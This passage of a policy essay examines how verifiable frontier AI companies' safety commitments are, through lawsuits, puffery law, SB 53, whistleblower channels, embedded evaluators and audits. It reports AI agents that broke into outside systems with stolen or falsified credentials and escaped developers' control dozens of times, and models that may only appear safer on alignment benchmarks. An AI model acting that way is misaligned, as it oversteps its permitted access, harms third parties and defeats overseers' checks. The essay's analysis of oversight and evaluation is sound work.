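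- The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state cites the misleading statements, the development of highly capable models without matching safeguards, and the agents' own use of stolen or falsified credentials.
- The law of public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with the public's use of property. Here the state cites the break-ins and the continuing danger to anyone whose computers are connected to the internet.

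A likely reason for the choice is that these laws are easier to apply to loose assurances about testing. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI violated its published framework or another specific duty in the law, or made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. To prove a deceptive practice under the Unfair Competition Law, it has to show that OpenAI's statements, on any subject, were likely to mislead the public. A nuisance claim doesn't require a promise.

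The older law may also carry the larger penalty. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, but courts can count far more than 400. In a case about surgical mesh, California's courts counted Johnson & Johnson's deceptive brochures and other communications separately and fined it $302 million, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits and change its practices.

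OpenAI said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong. It had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it does not address whether the earlier assurances were true.

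The case weakens premise 2 somewhat, because fairly loose assurances have led to a serious lawsuit. But no court has ruled on it yet, and the facts came out in an unusual way, because the models attacked a company that kept good records and was willing to publish what it found. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. The need for these warnings suggests that many of the organisations had not noticed. An outsider who relied on visible damage would have missed most of these incidents.

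Even the state has struggled to get the facts. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A judge can now order the company to produce more information. More precise promises would not have given the state the power to compel disclosure.

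### Why vague assurances are legally safer

OpenAI may argue that some of its assurances were too general to mislead anyone. American courts often accept this defence and call such statements puffery, meaning they are so vague or obviously promotional that no reasonable person would rely on them. The doctrine is best developed in securities cases, where investors sue a company after bad news has driven down its share price. These investors must show that the company misstated something a reasonable investor would have considered important.

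In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had said it had policies and procedures for following the rules and would devote significant resources to compliance. Its code of ethics stressed integrity. Medicare's regulator then found serious failings and barred the company from enrolling new Medicare customers. The federal appeals court in New York dismissed the case. The court called the code's statements "a textbook example of puffery" and thought the remarks about compliance were too tentative and generic for an investor to rely on.

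The appeals court that covers California reached a similar result in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). Hewlett-Packard had promoted its code of conduct after an earlier scandal. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, later resigned after an investigation found that he had violated the code. The court held that such a code is "inherently aspirational", so a company that tells its staff to be honest is not stating as fact that all of them are. The court also considered that securities regulators require companies to disclose their codes, so publishing one should not by itself make a company liable.

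Courts treat precise statements differently. JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel manufacturer, told investors that it had pollution-control equipment and teams that monitored its waste around the clock. In *Meyer v. Jinkosolar* (2014), the same New York court let investors sue because this description would have reassured them that the precautions were working, while the company had allegedly left out that the precautions were failing. In the Cigna case, the court pointed out that JinkoSolar's statements were more detailed than Cigna's.

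California's courts make the same distinction in consumer cases. EchoStar, a satellite television company, advertised "crystal clear" pictures, fifty channels and an on-screen guide covering seven days. In *Consumer Advocates v. EchoStar* (2003), the court dismissed the claim about the pictures as puffery but let the claims about the channels and the guide proceed. In the suit against OpenAI, the claim of "robust" monitoring resembles the one about crystal clear pictures, while the claim of "constant" oversight is closer to the one about the seven-day guide.

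Courts have good reasons for this. If every company that praised honesty were liable whenever an employee lied, companies would stop publishing codes of conduct, and judges would have to decide how much honesty is enough. But their approach also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague safety commitments. Suppose one company says "we take monitoring seriously", while another says that a person reviews every alert within 30 minutes, when in fact this happens for 97 percent of alerts. Only the second company has made a false statement, even though it probably monitors its models better.

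SB 53 removes part of this problem. A developer must comply with its framework whether or not anyone relied on it, so it cannot defend a clear breach by calling the whole document aspirational. But the law also strengthens the incentive to be vague, because breaking a precise promise, as with Anthropic's three-day delay in testing, could now violate state law. If a framework contained 40 dated tasks a year and the company had a 2 percent chance of missing each one, it would have a 55 percent chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55), a risk it could avoid by promising to test its models "regularly" instead.

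The fines alone should not drive a large company to do this. Even if every failure drew the maximum fine, 40 tasks that each had a 2 percent chance of failure would cost it $800,000 a year on average, and a court would presumably fine it far less for a three-day delay. Private lawsuits, hostile headlines and a formal finding of illegality are more worrying, and the lawyers who review a framework have to consider them all.

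It is unclear how much this has influenced the frameworks. xAI switched from "would" to "may" before SB 53 became law, so the duty to comply cannot by itself explain the change, though the bill was already before the legislature. Competition and the difficulty of choosing a good threshold could produce the same retreat.

A legislature can counter the incentive by requiring a minimum level of precision, so that a company cannot escape liability by deleting its numbers. The EU's code of practice partly does this with its measurable risk tiers. California requires companies to describe their thresholds and holds them to those descriptions, but lets them choose how exact to be. Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law's minimum as little more than adopting a voluntary plan, being honest about it and not violating it. The safest way for a company to meet that minimum is to adopt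 a plan that is hard to violate.

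## Checking by employees, auditors and evaluators with inside access

The Midas Project and the journalists who asked about Google's missing model card worked from published documents. By contrast, a financial auditor examines a company's contracts, invoices and bank records before giving an opinion on whether its accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" its financial position. No single number defines what is fair, but auditors can apply the phrase because they have access to the books and know how to read them.

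Their work suggests the main objection to premise 2, the claim that outsiders can notice a breach only if the wording is precise. If a person with access and expertise can judge whether a company met a broad standard, precise wording matters most to observers who have neither. The invented company could then keep the wording of its promise of "appropriate safeguards" and make it more credible by giving a competent reviewer access.

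| Observer | What they can see | How much judgement they can exercise | What they can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Published documents, released models, leaks | Little, unless experts help | Publicise it |
| Rater | Published documents, companies' answers to surveys | Some, but only about disclosed facts | Lower a grade |
| Regulator | What companies must file, and what an investigation can compel | Depends on its technical staff | Fine the company, sue it or demand changes |
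| Auditor | Internal records that the contract covers | A lot, if the contract asks for more than a checklist | Refuse to approve |
| Embedded evaluator | Models, internal data and staff, within an agreed scope | A lot | Publish a verdict, subject to redactions |
| Employee | Whatever the job involves | A lot, in their own field | Report it, refuse to take part, or resign |

Employees and embedded evaluators see the most but cannot force the company to act, while regulators, who can, mostly see what companies send them. Whoever discovers a breach therefore usually has to convince somebody else. A precisely worded commitment can help with that, even if the discoverer didn't need the precision to recognize the breach.

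### What employees can safely report

The invented company's biologists watched its model solve problems that the laboratory test leaves out. They could judge whether its safeguards were appropriate without using a number, but they would risk their jobs by sharing that judgment. Resigning first does not always protect an employee. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise it.

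SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their frameworks, also protects some whistleblowers. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These provisions cover reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to a newspaper.

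A clear rule makes it much easier to report a violation. An employee who knows that a model scored 63 against a limit of 60, and that the company released it without the promised 200 hours of test attacks, plainly has reasonable cause to believe the company broke its rules. If the company promised only "appropriate safeguards", the employee has to guess whether a court would find that belief reasonable, and managers will reply that they considered the matter carefully. Employees can report a "specific and substantial" danger whatever the framework's wording, but such a danger is hard to prove before an accident has happened.

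These provisions cover only staff who deal with safety incidents, so the engineer who saw a test score on a colleague's screen might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law is broader and protects any employee who tells the authorities about what they reasonably believe is a violation of a statute. Since SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, the general law should now protect the engineer.

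SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who makes a report, and share reports with directors at least quarterly. Anthropic had promised something similar in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy. Staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, of possible non-compliance. The company promised to investigate, to protect those who reported from retaliation, and to let staff take complaints about the officer to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

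There is little public evidence of how well any of these channels work. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of reports from covered employees. None of the disputes over OpenAI, Google and xAI is publicly known to have begun with a report by the company's own staff. Some staff may have reported in confidence, some may have been afraid to, and others may have had nothing to report. Employees sometimes speak openly about rivals, as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic did when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, but they know much less about a rival's conduct than about their own employer's.

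### The case for auditing

Audits are meant to give inside access to people whose careers don't depend on the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts get deep, secure access to non-public information, verify a company's safety claims, and assess its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage also led the 2020 paper on verifiable claims.

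They argued that public transparency cannot serve this purpose, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. For example, a full description of a company's defences against theft would help thieves, and most readers could not tell whether the defences were good. An auditor can examine the defences and publish only a conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second level, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors have more access, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the organisation as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The top two levels are not yet technically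 or organisationally feasible, so even a good auditor must take some things on trust.

Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now work as evaluators inside AI companies, so they have a professional interest in the growth of auditing. But their argument about confidentiality does not depend on that interest, and Anthropic's redactions in November support the argument.

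Inside access also lets reviewers see risks that arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its launch. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. That danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the model, and tests on the finished model would not reveal gaps in the monitoring.

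The comparison with financial auditors is imperfect because AI evaluators lack the detailed, shared rules that accountants use to decide how to treat a transaction. Those rules supply much of the precision missing from "present fairly". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that people were talking about verification and audits too early. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether a model has become safer or has merely learned to do well on them. Two expert auditors could therefore examine the same model with full access and disagree, much as two raters can disagree about a vague sentence.

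### The access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators inside access in late 2026, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the material would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, was commercially sensitive. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited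 rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Two of them have described their terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, on a continuing basis | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
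| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Company's control over publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential information; limits on the use of staff conversations | Redaction of non-public information; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

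The limit on publishing what staff say is unusual. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule may prevent evaluators from publishing office rumours, but it also means that an employee who tells Apollo about a problem can't count on the public hearing about it.

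Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce staff will see at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but cannot publish results about it. This restriction matters because such a model may be the most capable one OpenAI has. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report publicly which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

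Apollo has a similar right, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the arrangement. Apollo has already used its freedom to discuss its terms, saying by early December that its access was too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

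OpenAI's chief executive had pledged "employee-like access" on 12 September. Although that phrase is vague, Transluce easily judged that its own access was not comparable. The pledge apparently set no date, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI can say that the promise is still pending. Mowshowitz thought the pilots fell short of the pledge but plausibly satisfied a looser commitment OpenAI had made under a White House accord. The evaluators knew exactly what access they had and could compare it with the promise. A precise pledge would have added a deadline after which OpenAI was clearly late.

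### METR judges whether a risk is "low"

The review METR published on 20 October shows how an outsider can judge a standard. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

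Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its argument from eight main claims, most of which rate a risk in words. One is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four further claims, including ones about its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones, but rates such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of each. Whether the four together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are, because a single flaw in Anthropic's tests could undermine several at once. An expert can at least form a view on this, though a bright-line threshold would not help anyone decide it.

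METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Because this judgment rests mostly on limited capabilities, it may not hold for the next model. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

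The private evidence made METR less favourable to Anthropic on one point. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than that version implied. An outsider with only the published text could have checked whether Anthropic had issued a risk report on time, but not whether the text made its monitoring look stronger than it was.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked entirely from the internal version of the risk report. They wrote the review under terms that predated the October agreement and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company reviewed the text.

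METR had already shown in May that expert reviewers can accept a company's conclusion while rejecting its evidence. Anthropic had concluded in a report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". If Anthropic had promised only to publish a report with a survey in it, a journalist would have recorded the promise as kept.

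A company sometimes finds a problem because it has to show its records to someone. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

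### What the public must take on trust

Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the reviewer, and the more a company redacts, the more they have to take on trust. Early in 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. By contrast, Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report on research acceleration. Information about how a company speeds up its research is valuable to rivals, so companies may redact most heavily on the question that worries many safety researchers most.

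The company also decides whom to admit. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objected to a comparison by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with supervisors stationed inside banks. Banks cannot send government supervisors away, but Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

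METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in two reviews, which counts against the suspicion that these ties make it lenient. But in both reviews METR agreed that the risk was low, so neither verdict gave Anthropic a reason to stop anything. Nobody yet knows how a company would treat a reviewer whose verdict threatened a major release.

Auditors who depend on a client's fees also have a reason to please it. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it. Brundage and colleagues recommended standard contracts, to keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also wanted an official body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees accountants in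 the United States.

An embedded evaluator can replace precise wording, but only if enough people trust the evaluator. This follows from the earlier condition for keeping a promise, (*p* − *q*)*L* ≥ *b*. With the vague promise of appropriate safeguards, outsiders condemned the company 50 percent of the time if it broke the promise and 40 percent if it kept it. Suppose an embedded evaluator improves these rates to 80 percent and 10 percent. If everyone acts on the evaluator's verdict, the left side is 0.7 × $40 million = $28 million, well above the $10 million the company would gain from a breach and also above the $18 million under precise wording. But if customers and staff believe the evaluator only a third of the time, the left side drops to about $9 million, and the company is better off breaking its promise.

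### Regulators and compulsory audits

A regulator can investigate a company without its permission. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, and ask for corrective measures. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

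These powers provide access but largely let companies set the standards. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another company could count refusals as failures and make its model look much less dangerous. Martino Lena proposes that the regulator keep a public list of the points at which companies make such choices. Companies would have to explain each choice, but the regulator would not dictate it.

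Government reviewers may also come under political pressure. In the United States, the Commerce Department houses the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, which raised concerns about their independence.

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent private audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of this kind.

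Such audits can easily become checks on procedure alone. If an auditor asks only whether the invented company followed its own framework, a company that set its limit at 95 and released a model that scored 94 would pass. Brundage and colleagues warned that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and they wanted auditors to choose their own criteria and tests where necessary. An auditor who exercises judgement can catch a lenient limit but has to defend that judgement, whereas a checklist lets the auditor show the public exactly what the company did or failed to do.

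Six companies will face an earlier deadline than the one in Illinois. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of that month. By the same date, each must form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also "aims" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

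The agreement adds dates to an accord the companies signed in September, which had none. Anyone will be able to see on 1 January whether a company has announced an auditor. But the pledges are voluntary, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep the most visible part of its promise by hiring an auditor on time, even if it gave that auditor a narrow assignment.

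### Whether companies act on what reviewers find

An accurate verdict gives a company a reason to keep its promises only if the verdict has consequences. The most direct evidence on this comes from the Belfer Center's November 2026 study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, the researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

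Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

A company counted as responding to a finding only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly connected it with the finding. The 86 percent may therefore include faults that companies fixed quietly, and lawyers may well advise against publicly linking a fix to an outsider's criticism. The figure is better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether companies respond than that companies don't respond.

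Either explanation is a problem for the proposal to replace precise wording with expert review. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wanted companies to be required to fix the faults testers find, and wanted channels for telling the relevant outsiders about failed checks.

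Companies could word these duties precisely even when reviewers apply a broad standard. The invented company might promise to publish its reviewers' verdict within ten days and to hold the model back until they judge its safeguards appropriate. A journalist could check whether it did both without knowing what the reviewers saw.

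## Whether outside checking is the main purpose of thresholds

The argument from verifiability assumes that companies write thresholds largely so that outsiders can check them. If thresholds have other uses, a threshold that no journalist could check may still be worth having, and a company that rewrites its thresholds so that journalists can check them may make them less useful to its own staff.

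Thresholds have three other plausible uses. A threshold can get safeguards built, because staff must finish them before they can launch a model. It can protect managers from motivated reasoning, the habit of finding good arguments for what one already wants to do. It can also give lawmakers text to copy. Each use would lead a company to write its thresholds differently.

| Purpose | Who uses the threshold | Expected wording |
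|---|---|---|
| Outside checking | People without inside access | A sharp trigger, based on facts that the company publishes |
| Getting work done | Staff in many departments | A demanding but reachable target, with detail on the safeguards and who is responsible for them |
| Guarding against motivated reasoning | Managers about to decide on a release | A sharp trigger, fixed before the results arrive and hard to change, but not necessarily public |
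| Text for lawmakers | Legislators and other companies | General categories and procedures that any developer could adopt |

Precise wording therefore doesn't prove that a company meant outsiders to check its commitment. Suppose the invented company had told only its board about the limit of 60. When the model scored 63, managers who wanted to release it would have struggled to convince the board that 65 had been the sensible limit all along. A secret rule can restrain managers as effectively as a published one if the board enforces it.

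### What the designers wanted

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. Looking back in February 2026, Karnofsky gave three goals for the early policies:

- **Pressure to build safeguards.** A company that has called it unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain safeguards will try hard to have them ready.
- **A testbed for regulation.** Lawmakers can more easily require a safeguard that several companies already use or have endorsed.
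- **A shared understanding of risk.** Tests tied to particular dangers would help people agree on whether models were becoming dangerous.

Karnofsky argues that the first two goals never required ironclad commitments. A company will work to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it has publicly linked to safety, even if it is free to drop the standard. A widely used safeguard can also shape a law, whether or not anyone has promised to keep the safeguard. He says a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

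Karnofsky was defending a decision to loosen commitments, so it is useful to check his account against earlier documents. METR's 2023 announcement supports most of it. METR recommended the policies mainly because they would show developers which protective measures to prioritise, let companies try out procedures that regulators might later adopt, and appeal to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. The Carnegie Endowment paper repeated the last point a year later. METR did not include outside checking among these main reasons, although it wanted outsiders to be able to check and hoped that adopting a policy would be a "strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would behave. It also suggested an escape clause that would let a developer carry on if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, as long as it told its employees, its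 board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic described similar aims when it released version 3.0 of its policy. It had hoped the policy would force it to build safeguards, encourage rivals to adopt similar policies, and create more agreement about the risks. It had also hoped governments would help with the hardest safeguards by the time it needed them. It judged that the policy had largely failed to create agreement, partly because its models had approached some thresholds without clearly passing them.

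Outsiders had reason to expect something firmer. Anthropic called its pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its scaling policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. An early commentary, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, welcomed the policies partly because they would help outsiders predict what AI companies would do. Mowshowitz recounted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when Anthropic dropped the commitment, some critics concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenters disputed whether an earlier promise to delay "if needed" had applied even if rivals did not delay.

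Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. The people who designed the thresholds may have cared most about how thresholds would affect companies internally, but Anthropic also gained trust from readers who took the pause commitment at face value.

### Resistance to jailbreaks at Anthropic

Karnofsky's main evidence that thresholds lead to safety work is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Anthropic's policy required stronger protection once a model might help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. To meet this requirement, the company's researchers developed classifiers, which are programs that scan users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic put the stronger safeguards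 into effect in May 2025.

Building the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, keep them running cheaply, and update them as those systems changed. Other staff had to answer customers who complained when the classifiers blocked harmless requests, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same checks. These people worked in different departments under different managers, and they didn't all agree about what was dangerous.

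According to Karnofsky, the policy made it clear to all the departments that Anthropic was aiming for strong protection. The executive in charge of the policy met with them regularly to coordinate the work. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like it.

The goal of "high robustness" was more a standard than a bright-line threshold, but staff could still work towards it because they could ask someone what it required.

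Information security went less smoothly, partly because staff read the goal differently. Some thought Anthropic was trying to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, while others thought the goal didn't cover such insiders. Karnofsky considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic could probably have met the looser one without limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which was one of its main new measures. Precise wording would have helped here even if no outsider had read the policy.

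Karnofsky thought the safeguards for still more capable models were so demanding that they no longer created urgency, and concluded that the best targets are ambitious but achievable. But a company that chooses a target because its staff can reach it may still leave the risk too high. Karnofsky acknowledges that choosing targets this way is incompatible with the old approach, which started from what would make the risk low.

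All of this comes from an insider. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and had pushed for the looser version for about a year. There is also no comparison case to rule out that Anthropic would have built the classifiers anyway, to avoid a scandal or prepare for regulation. Anthropic reports that some other companies have adopted classifiers for biological weapons, but they may have copied Anthropic or responded to the same pressures. Better evidence would come from a company that set public goals for some safeguards and not for other, equally difficult ones.

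Karnofsky offers some limited evidence that the policy may have changed what staff worked on, though not always for the better. Karnofsky worries that its emphasis on protecting model weights drew effort away from routine security, and is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved all the effort it received.

The case does not cleanly separate internal pressure from outside checking either. Public embarrassment is a form of outside checking because it depends on outsiders noticing the failure. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, staff who proposed changing the classifiers often heard that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Expecting awkward questions was enough to put pressure on staff, without readers having to prove a breach.

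Some of the other incentives that Karnofsky mentions, such as annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews, work without public scrutiny, but they restrain only people below the top executives. If the executives want to abandon a goal, they are unlikely to punish anyone for missing it, so the pressure has to come from the board or from outside.

Anthropic now relies on goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promises to grade its own progress openly. Five weeks after publishing the first set, it announced that it had achieved two of them by launching several ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Staff could tell from both goals what to do, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it met them.

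### Internal learning and external accountability

In their study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues distinguish two functions of frameworks. A framework can guide learning inside a company, which records its current practice and adapts as its understanding improves. Phrases like "may consider" can be appropriate for this. A framework can also make the company accountable to outsiders, who need specific commitments they can verify. The researchers judge that current frameworks fit the first function better, but they take no position on which function frameworks should serve.

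Their judgement is convincing about accountability but perhaps generous about learning. A framework meant to push work through a large company should make clear who is in charge, yet nine of the twelve companies got no credit for having an executive responsible for risk. Protection against motivated reasoning also looks weak. OpenAI has a safety advisory group that can challenge management, but the company's leaders may decide without the group taking part. Google DeepMind and xAI loosened their wording without clearly explaining why. That should be difficult under a framework meant to hold managers to an earlier decision. Companies may have stricter unpublished arrangements.

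The published texts consist mostly of general categories and procedures, which is weak evidence that they were intended for lawmakers. Text for lawmakers would probably look like this, but so would text from a company that only wanted to keep its options open.

### What lawmakers took from the frameworks

Lawmakers took up the idea in California's SB 53. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators noted that major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other companies already did, and would penalise companies that broke the commitments in their frameworks.

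Legislators copied the form of the frameworks more than any particular threshold. Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. A California State Assembly committee backed amendments that would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold, but the final law requires them only to describe the thresholds and summarize risk assessments.

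SB 53 mentions "external verifiability" in connection with the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to those definitions each year, it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who falls under them. The law has no such requirement for the thresholds in a company's framework.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to the idea of guarding against motivated reasoning. Companies must define their risk tiers in advance, but the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) lets them update their frameworks "as appropriate". A company could therefore loosen a tier after seeing its test results, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the protection when it says that defining tiers in advance prevents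 companies from adjusting their tolerance just before deciding on a release. The company would still have to record how and why it made the change, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it.

The code also requires companies to assess their frameworks at least once a year and list any cases in which they failed to follow them, with reasons. This could help a company learn as well as help a regulator check. Companies can now draw on the law in turn, through a template framework that METR (2025) released for anyone to copy freely and that is based mainly on the EU code.

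Anthropic responded by separating the two functions. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. In the same announcement, it praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices as models improved or competition intensified. About two months later, it openly removed the pause commitment from the voluntary policy. If courts accept the separation, breaking the voluntary policy will not in itself violate SB 53. But they may reject it, because the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

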